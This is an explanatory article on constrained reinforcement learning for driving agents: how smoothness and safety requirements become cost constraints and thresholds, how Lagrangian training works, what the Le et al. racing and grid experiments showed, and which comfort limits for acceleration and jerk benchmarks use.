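# Turning driving requirements into cost constraints for reinforcement learning agents

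## What is a cost constraint, and how does an agent learn under one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and the agent must keep its total cost under a limit while still seeking higher scores. Researchers have applied it to simulated robots, video-game characters and simulated cars.

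The instruction "drive fast, but smoothly and safely" can be split into an objective and two constraints. More progress per minute is better, with no natural stopping point, so "fast" suits the objective, which is the quantity the agent maximises. Passengers only need a ride that is smooth enough, and a car could give the smoothest possible ride by staying parked. "Smoothly" and "safely" therefore each become a constraint, made up of a cost that accumulates whenever the car drives roughly or dangerously and a threshold, the largest total the designer will accept. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses nearly the same example, a car that should minimise travel time while staying safe, comfortable or fuel-efficient. The mathematics doesn't require this split, and an ambulance service and a chauffeur service might well divide the instruction differently.

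### The problem in symbols

At each time step the car is in a state s, which includes its speed, its place in the lane and the vehicles around it. The agent picks an action a, which is some combination of steering, throttle and brake. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so that in the same state the agent brakes 30% of the time and coasts 70% of the time. The agent receives a reward R(s, a) after each action, for instance the metres of road covered in that step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive.

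Usually later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps ahead counts about half as much as one now, and a reward 45 steps ahead about a tenth. Discounting keeps the sum finite even when a drive has no fixed end. The agent's objective is then

J_R(π) = expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

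where "expected" means averaged over all the ways the traffic, and the policy's own element of chance, might turn out.

States, actions, rewards and the probabilities that lead from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions C, each with its threshold d. The cumulative cost J_C(π) has the same formula as J_R(π), with C in place of R. The whole problem fits on a line:

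maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d for each cost.

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) framework comes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) refers readers to that book for the theory. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formalise safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from acting dangerously while it is still learning. Driving researchers still use the framework. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), who work on junctions without traffic lights, call the CMDP a representative formulation of safe reinforcement learning.

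A stricter type of constraint caps the cost of every step, not just the total. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software toolkit for training driving agents, describes both types. The discussion here concerns the cumulative type.

### Indicator costs and magnitude costs

The simplest cost is an indicator, which is 1 if a named event occurs in a step and 0 if it doesn't. In one of the toolkit's tasks, the cost is 1 for each step in which a small simulated race car exceeds 1.5 metres per second. In another, set in a more realistic simulator, the cost is 1 whenever the car hits something or leaves the road.

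Indicators can also express requirements about what the car should do. "Keep a two-second gap" becomes a cost of 1 for every step with a shorter gap. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022), a study of video-game characters, recommends inverting the indicator this way rather than assigning a negative cost when the requirement is met. A negative cost is a bonus, and an agent that collects a bonus at every step has a reason to prolong the drive.

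A magnitude cost grows with the size of the fault. For a simulated racing car, Le and colleagues used an indicator cost for braking, as a stand-in for rough driving, and a magnitude cost for distance from the centre of the lane. An indicator cost for speeding is the same at one kilometre per hour over the limit as at fifty over. A magnitude cost is higher at fifty, but its total is harder to interpret, because a few large faults and many small ones can add up to the same number.

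### What a threshold of 2 permits

Suppose the designer sets a threshold of 2 on an indicator cost for braking. With discounting, later braking steps count less toward the threshold, so it is not a limit of two braking steps per drive.

The cumulative cost is the sum, over all steps, of the probability of braking at step t multiplied by the weight γ^t. Call the sum of the weights alone Z. Dividing the cumulative cost by Z gives a weighted average of the braking probabilities, which has to lie between 0 and 1. So the condition J_C ≤ d amounts to a condition on a rate:

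rate of braking ≤ d / Z.

For a long drive, Z comes to 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, Z is 20, so a threshold of 2 allows braking in 2/20, or 10%, of discount-weighted steps.

Discounting gives earlier steps more weight. The first 45 steps hold about 90% of the total weight, and they last only four and a half seconds if the agent makes ten decisions a second. An agent that brakes only in the first two steps has a cumulative cost of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2. An agent that doesn't brake for the first 100 steps, then brakes at every step for the rest of the drive, also meets the threshold, with a cumulative cost of about 0.12. The share of braking permitted also depends on the length of the drive. Over a drive of only ten steps, the total weight Z is about 8, so the same threshold permits braking in roughly 25% of the discount-weighted steps.

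Practice often departs from the formula, probably for reasons like these. Roy and colleagues derive the conversion with discount weights but measure rates by averaging the cost equally over all collected steps. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) constrains the undiscounted total cost of an episode. Without discounting, Z is the number of steps. The paper's simulated robots run for 1,000 steps per episode, so if each step in contact with a hazard has a cost of 1, a limit of 50 allows contact in 5% of steps. Comparing thresholds across papers requires knowing which convention each one follows.

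Dividing the threshold by Z also works for magnitude costs, but it gives an average size instead of a rate. With Z = 20, a threshold of 10 metres on distance from the lane centre allows a weighted average distance of half a metre.

### Feasible and binding thresholds

A policy is feasible if it meets every threshold. A set of thresholds is feasible if at least one policy meets them all, and it's easy to choose a set that no policy can meet. In city traffic, for example, there is very likely no policy that meets a threshold of zero on both braking and collisions.

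A designer may want to know before training whether any policy can satisfy all the constraints. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, treats this as a separate problem. With finitely many states and actions and one shared discount factor, the problem reduces to a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can normally solve. If the policy must never choose actions at random, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Even the easier version is mostly impractical for driving, so in practice the designer trains an agent and checks whether it meets the constraints. Le and colleagues point out that the linear-programming approach needs a small state space and a complete model of how the world responds to each action.

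A threshold is binding if it changes the best policy. Suppose the fastest agent would brake in 12% of steps without a constraint. A threshold equivalent to 10% then binds, and one equivalent to 15% has no effect. Roy and colleagues claim that a rate has a clear meaning for behaviour, provided that the threshold binds and training finds a feasible policy. If a designer sets 15% and observes 12%, the observed rate reflects the road and the objective rather than the threshold.

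### The Lagrangian method

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so something has to turn an objective and a threshold into one. The usual tool is the Lagrangian method, which *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for cars, describes as the most commonly used algorithm in constrained reinforcement learning. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that can't go below zero, and combines everything into

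L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

To see why this helps, suppose an opponent sees the agent's policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the threshold, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy meets the threshold, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

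Training approximates that contest with a loop.

1. Hold λ fixed and train the agent with any ordinary method on the reward R − λC.
2. Let the agent drive, and estimate its cumulative cost J_C from those drives.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop once λ and J_C have settled.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gives an update in which the multiplier λ rises when J_C is above d and falls when J_C is below it. With several costs, each has its own multiplier.

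Here are four rounds with invented numbers, for a braking cost with d = 2, η = 0.5 and Z = 20.

| Round | λ during training | Measured J_C | Braking rate | J_C − d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 25% | +3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 15% | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 8% | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 10% | 0 | 1.8 |

In round 1 braking carries no penalty, and the agent brakes a lot. By round 2 a step that earns 1 unit of progress but involves braking is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent brakes only where doing so earns enough reward later to make up for the penalty. In round 3 the agent becomes too cautious about braking, and λ falls a little. In round 4 the cost equals the threshold and λ stays at 1.8. The designer chose only the threshold of 2, and training adjusted λ to 1.8, though in a case this simple a fixed penalty of 1.8 from the start would have produced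 the same result.

A threshold of d = 6 would not be binding, because the first round's cost of 5 is already below it. The update would make λ negative, so the max(0, …) would hold it at zero and the agent would train as if there were no constraint. If no policy could get the cost below 3, a threshold of 2 would be infeasible. λ would keep growing by at least 0.5 every round, and the penalty would eventually outweigh any reward for making progress. A multiplier that keeps climbing can therefore be a sign of an infeasible threshold, but Roy and colleagues observe that λ can also grow very large when the required behaviour is possible and the agent just takes a long time to discover it.

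Real implementations train the policy and the multiplier λ in parallel, rather than finishing the policy before each update of λ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this as the common approach. The policy has to learn faster than the multiplier. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a learning rate of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.00001 for the multiplier. Convergence proofs have relied on a gap of this kind, but Stooke and colleagues point out that, as a result, the agent may go through many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. This is harmless in a simulator but would not be on a public road.

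A large λ also makes training unstable, because each change to the policy becomes too big. To prevent this, Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so the weights on reward and cost always sum to 1. At λ = 1.8, the reward has a weight of about 0.36 and the cost about 0.64.

### When the best policy needs a coin toss

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* cites a guarantee that, with unlimited data, the loop converges to the optimal policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that the best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise, which the table above does not show.

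Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only two driving styles are available. The brisk style makes 100 units of progress at a cumulative braking cost of 3.2, and the gentle style makes 88 at a cost of 0.8. If the threshold is 2, the brisk style is not feasible and the gentle style uses less than half of the allowed cost. Choosing between them by a coin toss before each drive gives an average cost of 2 and average progress of 94, which is better than anything feasible without the coin. If the agent is instead scored on progress minus the multiplier λ times cost, the brisk style scores higher when λ is below 5, the gentle style scores higher when λ is above 5, and both score 84 when λ is exactly 5. Even an agent trained at λ = 5 therefore has no reason to mix the two styles in the right proportion. When λ is adjusted during training, it hovers around 5 and the policy switches back and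 forth between the two styles.

Le and colleagues deal with this by keeping the policies from every round and drawing one at random at the start of each drive. The method is mathematically sound, but according to the blog post, engineers probably couldn't defend it for autonomous driving, where someone may have to explain afterwards why the car did what it did. As a compromise, Le and colleagues also suggest picking the best single policy from the collection.

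### Two changes to the loop

The flipping is an extreme case of a general weakness, which is that λ lags behind the agent's behaviour. Because λ is a running sum of past excesses, it stays high for a while after the agent starts keeping costs within the threshold, and low for a while after the agent stops. Stooke and colleagues adjust λ with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard method in control engineering. This adds a term for the current excess and a term for any rise in cost since the last round, so λ reacts sooner and swings less. Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update to a small step that should keep the estimated costs within their thresholds, with a proven bound on how far one step can overshoot.

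## What happened when a racing agent was limited in braking and distance from the lane centre?

Le and colleagues tried the Lagrangian loop on CarRacing, a small driving simulator from OpenAI. They wanted an agent to get round the track quickly while braking less and staying closer to the lane centre than an agent trained on the game's own score. Their agent met both limits and performed comparably to the unconstrained agent on the main objective. They knew of no earlier work that had learned a policy under two or more constraints from input as complex as images.

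### The track and the two costs

The agent receives three successive colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, which show how the car is moving. It can steer left, straight or right, switch the gas on or off, and brake at a strength of 0.2 or not at all. These choices combine into 12 actions, six of which include braking. The car holds each chosen action for three frames.

The track has 281 tiles. The agent earns 1000/281, about 3.56, for each tile it reaches for the first time, and loses 0.1 at every time step. Its goal is to cover more than 95% of the tiles, which earns about 950 before the time penalty. The penalty is mild, since one tile makes up for 35 steps. Discounting adds some incentive to drive fast, because a tile counts for less the later the car reaches it.

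The two constraint costs are an indicator of whether the car is braking and the straight-line distance from the car to the nearest point on the centre of the track. Le and colleagues expected limits on both to conflict with speed, because a fast driver cuts corners and brakes often to make the turns. The simulator's brake has only one strength, so counting braking steps doesn't miss any differences in force.

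Le and colleagues first trained an agent without constraints, letting it practise freely in the simulator. They used a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a standard method in which a neural network learns to predict the return from each action. The agent scored well, but its driving looked "non-smooth" on video. They then set each threshold at about 75% of the DDQN agent's cumulative cost, so that agent necessarily fails both. If it had braked in 20% of discount-weighted steps, for example, the new agent could brake in 15%. Whether a quarter less braking makes the ride smooth depends on how much the DDQN agent braked.

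### Learning from recorded drives

The constrained agent learned without driving, from a fixed set of drives by the DDQN agent with some randomness in the actions. The set held about 94,000 transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action, the situation that followed and the costs. The preprint reports about 1,500 drives, while the conference version by Le and colleagues reports about 5,000 for the same number of transitions. The average drive therefore had about 63 transitions by the first count or about 19 by the second. Either way, it was much shorter than the longest drive, which ran for 469 time steps. Every drive began at the same point, so the data probably cover the first stretch of track better than the last.

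Learning from records is attractive for real cars because companies already have driving logs and would rather not run a half-trained agent on a road. Designers can also change a cost and recompute it for old drives without collecting new ones. This works only for costs they can calculate from the logs, which is easy for braking but usually impossible for whether a passenger felt sick.

Each round of training had four steps. Le and colleagues wrote the problem as minimising costs, so a reward is a negative cost.

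1. **Learn a policy.** The method is fitted Q iteration. Every recorded transition gets one combined cost, which is the main cost plus the two constraint costs times their current weights. A neural network Q then learns to predict the total combined cost of taking an action in a situation and acting as well as possible afterwards. The target for each transition is

 target = combined cost of this step + γ × (lowest Q among the actions in the next situation).

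The network starts with random weights. Training fits it to the targets, recomputes the targets with the improved network, and repeats, so each pass carries information about costs one decision further back. The policy then picks the action with the lowest Q-value.

2. **Estimate what the policy would cost.** The method is fitted Q evaluation, which Le and colleagues introduced in this paper. It runs the same regression with two changes: it uses one cost at a time, and it replaces the lowest Q in the next situation with the Q of the action the policy would actually pick there. Three separate runs estimate the main objective, the braking total and the distance total.

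3. **Adjust the weights.** A fixed total of 10 is divided among braking, distance and an idle share that penalises nothing. A constraint whose estimated cost exceeds its threshold gets a larger share in the next round.

4. **Decide whether to stop.** The candidate answer is a mixture of all the policies so far, with equal chances. The program works out how bad the Lagrangian could get for this mixture if someone put the whole weight of 10 wherever it hurt most. It also trains a fresh policy against the average of the past weights and works out how well that does. Once the two numbers nearly agree, neither side has much left to gain, and training ends.

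At the start each share is 10/3, or about 3.33. A step that reaches a new tile has a main cost of 0.1 − 3.56 = −3.46, so if the car brakes in that step, the penalty cancels nearly all the benefit. Braking can still pay if it gets the car round a bend and on to more tiles. The shares move slowly after that. With the step size of 0.01 that Le and colleagues used, an excess of 1 over the braking threshold raises the braking weight by less than 1% in a round. (Their printed formula has a minus sign that would lower the weight on a violated constraint. Since they describe the weights as maximising the Lagrangian, this is presumably a slip in the notation.)

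### Can the agent know its braking cost without driving?

During training, the only evidence that a policy meets its thresholds comes from fitted Q evaluation, so Le and colleagues compared it with three other methods of estimating a policy's cost from drives made by a different policy.

One of these, importance sampling, reweights each recorded drive by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. The new policy never acts at random, so a single action that differs from the record gives the whole drive a weight of zero. This happens on almost every long drive, so the estimated cost was usually 0. The error is especially serious for a braking limit because an estimate of zero passes any threshold. Le and colleagues tried adding some randomness to the policy, but large errors remained.

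The other two methods combine importance sampling with a learned model of how the track responds to actions. The model was their weak part here because it had trouble predicting the scene several steps ahead. Fitted Q evaluation was clearly more accurate than all three methods on the racing data. The comparison used random samples of 10% to 100% of the transitions, with 30 trials each, but it tested only one selected policy.

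A theorem also bounds how far the final mixture can exceed its thresholds, assuming that the records cover the situations the new policy would get into and that the network can represent the costs exactly. Even then, it guarantees only approximate compliance. As printed, the bound includes a term at least twice the largest possible one-step cost, so it would allow the braking total to exceed its threshold by 2 or more, however much data the agent had. The evidence that the racing agent kept to its limits therefore comes much more from the experiment than from the theorem.

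### What the racing agent achieved

The agent exceeded the braking threshold in several early rounds. After that, the mixture met both thresholds, and its main objective kept improving. Le and colleagues call the final objective "comparable" with the DDQN agent's but don't give a percentage. The mixture also did significantly better than the policy that gathered the data, on the main objective and on both costs.

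The comparison with the data-gathering policy is the weaker of the two. Half of the twelve actions brake, so if the random actions in the recorded drives were picked equally from all twelve, they would have added a lot of unnecessary braking, which would be easy to improve on.

The comparison with the DDQN agent is more interesting because Le and colleagues had described speed, braking and lane position as directly conflicting. Perhaps a cut of a quarter is too small to slow the car much on this track. Or perhaps the DDQN agent was some way from optimal and often braked needlessly, in which case a better agent could brake less without slowing down. Le and colleagues report results only for limits set at 75% of the DDQN agent's costs, which can't distinguish between these explanations. Runs at 50% and 25% would have shown where the objective starts to get worse.

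The final mixture gave the early policies the same probability as the rest. This hardly mattered here, because the individual policies almost always met the constraints and tended to beat the data-gathering policy on the main objective. Replacing the mixture with a single policy, chosen by its estimates from fitted Q evaluation, would therefore have lost little.

The only measurement of smoothness was the braking count, which Le and colleagues call a proxy for smooth driving or acceleration. Their other evidence is video clips on their project page, labelled iteration 1 and iteration 5. They report no measure of acceleration or of how often the steering changed, and no passenger or viewer rated the ride. The omission of steering seems important in a simulator where the wheel has only three positions, because a car that brakes less but flicks between left and right would still count as smoother.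 So the experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to brake less under a threshold, but much weaker evidence that it learned to drive smoothly.

The agent also drove from a single starting point on what appears to be a single track, so the results don't show whether it would stay within its thresholds on a road with different bends.

### Would fixed weights have worked as well?

A simpler approach is to pick two penalty weights, train once and hope the result meets both thresholds. Le and colleagues tested this in two ways.

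They first used the weights from their own loop to train a different learner, least-squares policy iteration (LSPI). LSPI predicts costs as a weighted sum of features, which is simpler than a full neural network. To help it, they supplied features from one of their best fitted-Q networks. The LSPI policies did well on the main objective but missed the thresholds by an unacceptable margin. This is weak evidence about fixed weights, because the learner changed along with the training scheme, and weights that suit one learner may not suit another.

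The second, fairer test was a grid search over combinations of the two weights, with both LSPI and fitted Q iteration. About 10% of the resulting policies met both thresholds, and none of these came from LSPI. Many policies did well on the main objective, but a small change in the weights often caused a large change in the constraint costs.

Fixed weights could work, then, if someone trained many policies and discarded most of them. With recorded data, this wastes computing time but endangers nobody. The number of training runs grows quickly as constraints are added. With ten candidate values per weight, two constraints require 100 runs and four require 10,000. The loop avoids that growth by adjusting all the weights together, though each round still involves training two policies and running several cost estimates.

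### A grid with holes

Le and colleagues ran a second experiment on FrozenLake, a game on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent moves one square at a time from a start to a goal, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into a hole. The main objective rewards reaching the goal. Stepping into a hole incurs a cost of 1, and the constraint sets a threshold of 0.1 on that cost.

This threshold is easier to interpret than the braking threshold. An episode can contain at most one fall, so without discounting, the cumulative cost is the probability of falling. A threshold of 0.1 allows one fall in ten attempts.

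The learned policy met the threshold throughout training. Its main objective rose to the best value that an unconstrained agent had reached with ordinary trial-and-error learning, and it beat the data-gathering policy on both measures. This problem is easier than the racing one, however, because falling into a hole ends the episode, so even an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal benefits from avoiding holes. The threshold probably wasn't binding by the end of training, and an unconstrained agent might well have met it too.

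The limit of 0.1 is roughly 75% of the cost of the policy that gathered the data, which implies that this policy fell in about 13% of its 5,000 recorded episodes. Le and colleagues describe the policy inconsistently. In the main text, it follows the shortest path to the goal, with some random worse moves added. In the appendix, it moves at random 95% of the time and follows a trained DDQN agent for the other 5%. An agent that moved almost entirely at random would very likely fall in far more than 13% of episodes, so the main text seems more accurate, and the two probabilities in the appendix may be swapped. Because the limit was based on this policy's cost, the inconsistency also makes it unclear how strict the limit was.

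### The same track with altered physics

In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a racing agent that learns to meet its thresholds in one simulator still meets them when the engine power or steering changes. They reused the recorded drives from the earlier racing study, with modified constraints. Yisong Yue was an author of both studies.

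The method accounts for a small probability β at every step that the car will unexpectedly end up in the worst possible situation. Here that is a "fail state" far off the track, where the car earns nothing for the rest of the drive. The future counts only if the car avoids the fail state, which happens with probability 1 − β at each step, so the agent can train as usual with the discount factor γ(1 − β) in place of γ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for their type of uncertainty. They also prove that, for uncertainty in general, the usual approach of choosing the best action one state at a time no longer works when constraints and robustness are combined.

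They trained three agents. The baseline had γ = 0.95 and no allowance for bad luck (β = 0), so it was the same method Le and colleagues used. The other two used discount factors of 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to β of about 2.6% and 5.3%. Each agent trained for 25 rounds, and the resulting mixtures then drove in simulators with altered engine power, inertia, braking strength or steering angle. The tests measured all costs with the original discount factor of 0.95, averaged over three random seeds.

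The agents with lower discount factors met their constraints better under the altered conditions. When the steering angle changed, they met more of the constraints and, at some settings, also scored better on the main objective than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues treat meeting the constraints as the main test and the objective as secondary.

The thresholds were 2 for braking and 4 for distance from the centre, on a scale from 0 to 10 at each step. Zhang and colleagues set both close to the baseline's own values, so that the baseline passed the braking constraint and failed the distance constraint. A small change in driving can therefore change whether an agent passes, and part of the difference between the agents may come from results that narrowly passed or failed.

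The written problem treats these numbers as lower limits, whereas the 2019 study used upper limits. Zhang and colleagues name the two constraints "slow driving" and "edge driving", and require the braking total to be at least 2 and the distance total to be at least 4. At a discount factor of 0.95 over a long drive, the car would have to brake in at least 10% of discount-weighted steps and average at least 0.2 out of 10 from the centre. The rest of the set-up mostly fits this reading. Higher constraint values are labelled as better in the results, and the fail state, where both totals stop growing, counts as violating every constraint.

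An agent trained exactly as printed, however, would learn to brake less. The Lagrangian subtracts a penalty when a total rises above its threshold, and the algorithm raises the penalty's weight in the same case.

Whether the braking limit is a minimum or a maximum also affects the theory. If braking must stay above a minimum, landing in a state with no further braking is the worst outcome, and the shortcut with the discount factor is sound. If braking must stay below a maximum, that same state is the best outcome for the constraint, and preparing for it doesn't protect against a car that brakes too much. The minimum reading is therefore more coherent, though it implies a sign error in the Lagrangian. On that reading, the 2024 experiment is evidence about whether constraints still hold after the car's physics change. It can't serve as a second test of smooth driving, because the agent had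 to brake more.

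## How are smooth, safe and lawful driving written as costs?

Counting braking steps suited the racing study, where the brake had only one strength, but a real car can slow down in many ways, and passengers will prefer some to others.

### Two ways to slow down

Suppose a car has to slow from 15 to 5 metres per second. If it brakes hard, the deceleration builds up to 5 m/s² over half a second, holds for 1.5 seconds and fades over another half second, so the manoeuvre takes 2.5 seconds. If it brakes gently, the deceleration takes just as long to build up and fade but peaks at 2 m/s², so the manoeuvre takes 5.5 seconds.

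Nearly everyone would call the gentle stop smoother. At ten steps a second, though, an indicator cost for braking adds up to 25 for the hard stop and 55 for the gentle one. A tight threshold on that cost gives an agent a reason to brake late and hard. Other costs rank the two stops differently (all totals are undiscounted):

| Cost | Hard stop | Gentle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with the brake on | 25 | 55 |
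| Deceleration, summed over time | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Squared deceleration, summed over time | 45.8 m²/s³ | 19.3 m²/s³ |
| Steps with deceleration above 4 m/s² | 17 | 0 |
| Peak jerk | 10 m/s³ | 4 m/s³ |

The two cars tie in summed deceleration because deceleration multiplied by time is the speed lost, and both lose 10 m/s. So a magnitude cost isn't always better than an indicator. If it grows in proportion to deceleration, it has the same total for any two ways of losing the same speed. Squaring the deceleration breaks the tie, because one second at 4 m/s² then adds twice as much cost as two seconds at 2 m/s². An indicator with a threshold, such as "deceleration above 4 m/s²", also works.

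The gentle stop takes 55 metres of road instead of 25, so the driver has to start braking 30 metres earlier and arrives one second later. An agent can drive this way only if it detects early enough that it needs to slow down.

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. In a simulation with steps of length Δt, it is

jerk = (acceleration now − acceleration one step ago) / Δt.

*Comparative Study of Cooperative Platoon Merging Control Based on Reinforcement Learning*, which trains agents to control a group of vehicles, penalizes jerk in two ways. One reward is minus the average jerk of all the vehicles in a step, and the other is minus the largest. With the average, a lurch by one vehicle in a group of ten counts for only a tenth as much as it would with the largest.

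Peak jerk is a maximum over the whole drive, but a cumulative cost is a sum, so a designer who cares about peaks needs a per-step cost that reflects them. One option is to sum squared jerk over time, which gives 100 m²/s⁵ for the hard stop and 16 m²/s⁵ for the gentle one. Another is to assign a cost of 1 to each step where jerk exceeds a limit. The designer must then choose both that limit and a threshold for the total cost.

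In *Motion Planner with Fixed-Horizon Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Complex Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Lin, Li and colleagues use both numbers for a simulated car at a Boston intersection. They set the comfort cost's limit at 4 m/s² and average the cost over ten 0.1-second steps, with a threshold of 0.1, so roughly one step in ten may exceed the limit. The hard stop would far exceed this threshold, since it stays above 4 m/s² for more than a full second. They call this a jerk cost, but the formula tests acceleration. As printed, it also assigns a cost when acceleration is below 4 m/s², which is presumably a mistake.

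A designer can also put a hard limit on jerk. *Adaptive Autopilot* (Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to follow another car on a motorway. Its reward includes jerk, but it also stops the acceleration from changing by more than 0.24 m/s² in a 0.08-second step, which caps jerk at 3 m/s³. The cap applies even in emergencies. A car that needs to brake at 5 m/s² would take 1.7 seconds to reach that deceleration instead of half a second, and from 15 m/s it would need about 8 more metres to stop. With only a cost on jerk, the agent could still brake sharply when the alternative is worse.

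### Bends and steering

None of these costs notices a car that takes bends too fast. For that the designer needs lateral acceleration, the sideways push that passengers feel:

lateral acceleration = speed² / radius of the bend = speed × yaw rate,

where the yaw rate is how quickly the car's heading turns, in radians per second. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a limit of 3 m/s² allows about 12 m/s, and a limit of 4.89 m/s² allows nearly 16 m/s.

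Steering needs its own cost, because a car that flicks between left and right on a straight road may never reach a high lateral acceleration. The natural formula is the change in steering angle since the last step divided by Δt, in degrees or radians per second. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a few studies instead penalise large steering angles or steering one way and then back. Penalising large angles seems the worst of these choices, since it penalises every car that turns a corner, however smoothly. Many of the studies in their review had no comfort term.

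The second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories for a few seconds at a time, has a related check. It compares each plan with the next and lowers the score if their accelerations, jerks or turning rates differ. A planner can therefore lose points for inconsistency between plans even if each plan is smooth.

### Where do the comfort limits come from?

The most widely copied limits belong to nuPlan, a benchmark from the driverless-car company Motional that tests driving programs in simulations built from recorded traffic. Motional's *nuplan-devkit* lists them:

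- acceleration along the road between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s²
- lateral acceleration up to 4.89 m/s²
- jerk up to 4.13 m/s³ along the road and 8.37 m/s³ in total
- yaw rate up to 0.95 rad/s, and yaw acceleration up to 1.93 rad/s²

Motional set these numbers by examining the trajectories of expert drivers, without using passenger ratings. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, describes an all-or-nothing check in which a drive that breaks any one of the bounds gets a comfort score of zero. It calls the scoring "hand-tuned" for its own dataset and simulator.

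The gentle stop just passes, with a jerk of 4 m/s³ against a limit of 4.13 m/s³, and the hard stop fails on both deceleration and jerk. In practice the gentle stop passes by a wider margin, because nuPlan measures jerk over a 1.5-second window. A straight line fitted to the deceleration over such a window, centred on a ramp, has a slope of about 4.8 m/s³ for the hard stop and 1.9 m/s³ for the gentle one. A jerk limit therefore means little unless the amount of smoothing is also specified.

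Limits fitted to one set of drivers may not suit another. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied nuPlan's scoring to recordings from four German cities and San Francisco, with many more pedestrians and cyclists. When they replayed the human drivers' actions under the default limits, the humans scored about 65 instead of about 90. They therefore loosened several limits, including braking to 6 m/s² and jerk to 6 m/s³.

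This is good evidence that some of the defaults didn't fit, but weaker evidence about comfort. According to the paper, most of the lost points came from safety checks. Also, the drone recordings were made at 12.5 frames a second, and converting them to 20 by linear interpolation could easily add jerk that no driver produced.

Other studies borrow or round their numbers. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses acceleration limits of −4 and 2 m/s², which are close to nuPlan's. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives typical comfort limits of 4 m/s³ for jerk and 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration.

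International standards offer limited help in writing a cost for smooth driving. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) cites a limit of 2.5 m/s³ on jerk during braking, apparently from the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control. That standard covers cars whose driver is supervising and can take over, and such a driver may tolerate more jerk than a passenger who is reading. ISO 2631 covers the effects of vibration on the body. Abouelazm and colleagues think it is impractical for driverless cars because it depends on the passenger's age, height and length of exposure.

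Passenger experiments suggest much lower limits. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) exposed people in a simulator to short pulses of motion, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³. The ISO 2631 model of vibration fitted the participants' ratings poorly. The ISO model of shocks did reasonably well, as did a model of how strong a motion feels, and acceleration has a large role in both. The intersection study, however, cites a 2023 experiment that found a strong linear correlation between jerk and perceived ride quality. It seems safest to include separate costs for acceleration and jerk.

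Nuplan's braking limit is about twice the strongest acceleration in that simulator study, so the ratings can't show how a passenger would feel near it. The energy study draws on another experiment for much stricter limits, of 1.25 m/s² and 1 m/s³. The differences are large when one works out the quickest way to get from 15 to 5 m/s under each set:

| Limits | Braking | Jerk | Derived from | Time | Distance |
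|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 4.05 m/s² | 4.13 m/s³ | Expert drivers' trajectories | 3.5 s | 35 m |
| Canevaro and colleagues | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s³ | nuPlan's limits, loosened for dense streets | 2.7 s | 27 m |
| Energy study | 1.25 m/s² | 1 m/s³ | Experiments on passenger comfort | 9.3 s | 93 m |

A car could hardly keep to the strictest set of limits in a city, where it rarely has 93 metres of warning about a pedestrian. One solution is to use more than one set, as *Comfort by Construction* (2026) does with a normal profile for seated occupants and an aggressive profile based on the extremes of human driving. It describes the aggressive limits as well within the car's physical capabilities, but beyond what almost any driver would choose or any occupant would accept. In a constrained problem, a designer could give each profile its own indicator cost, with a loose threshold for leaving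 the normal range and a very tight one for leaving the aggressive range.
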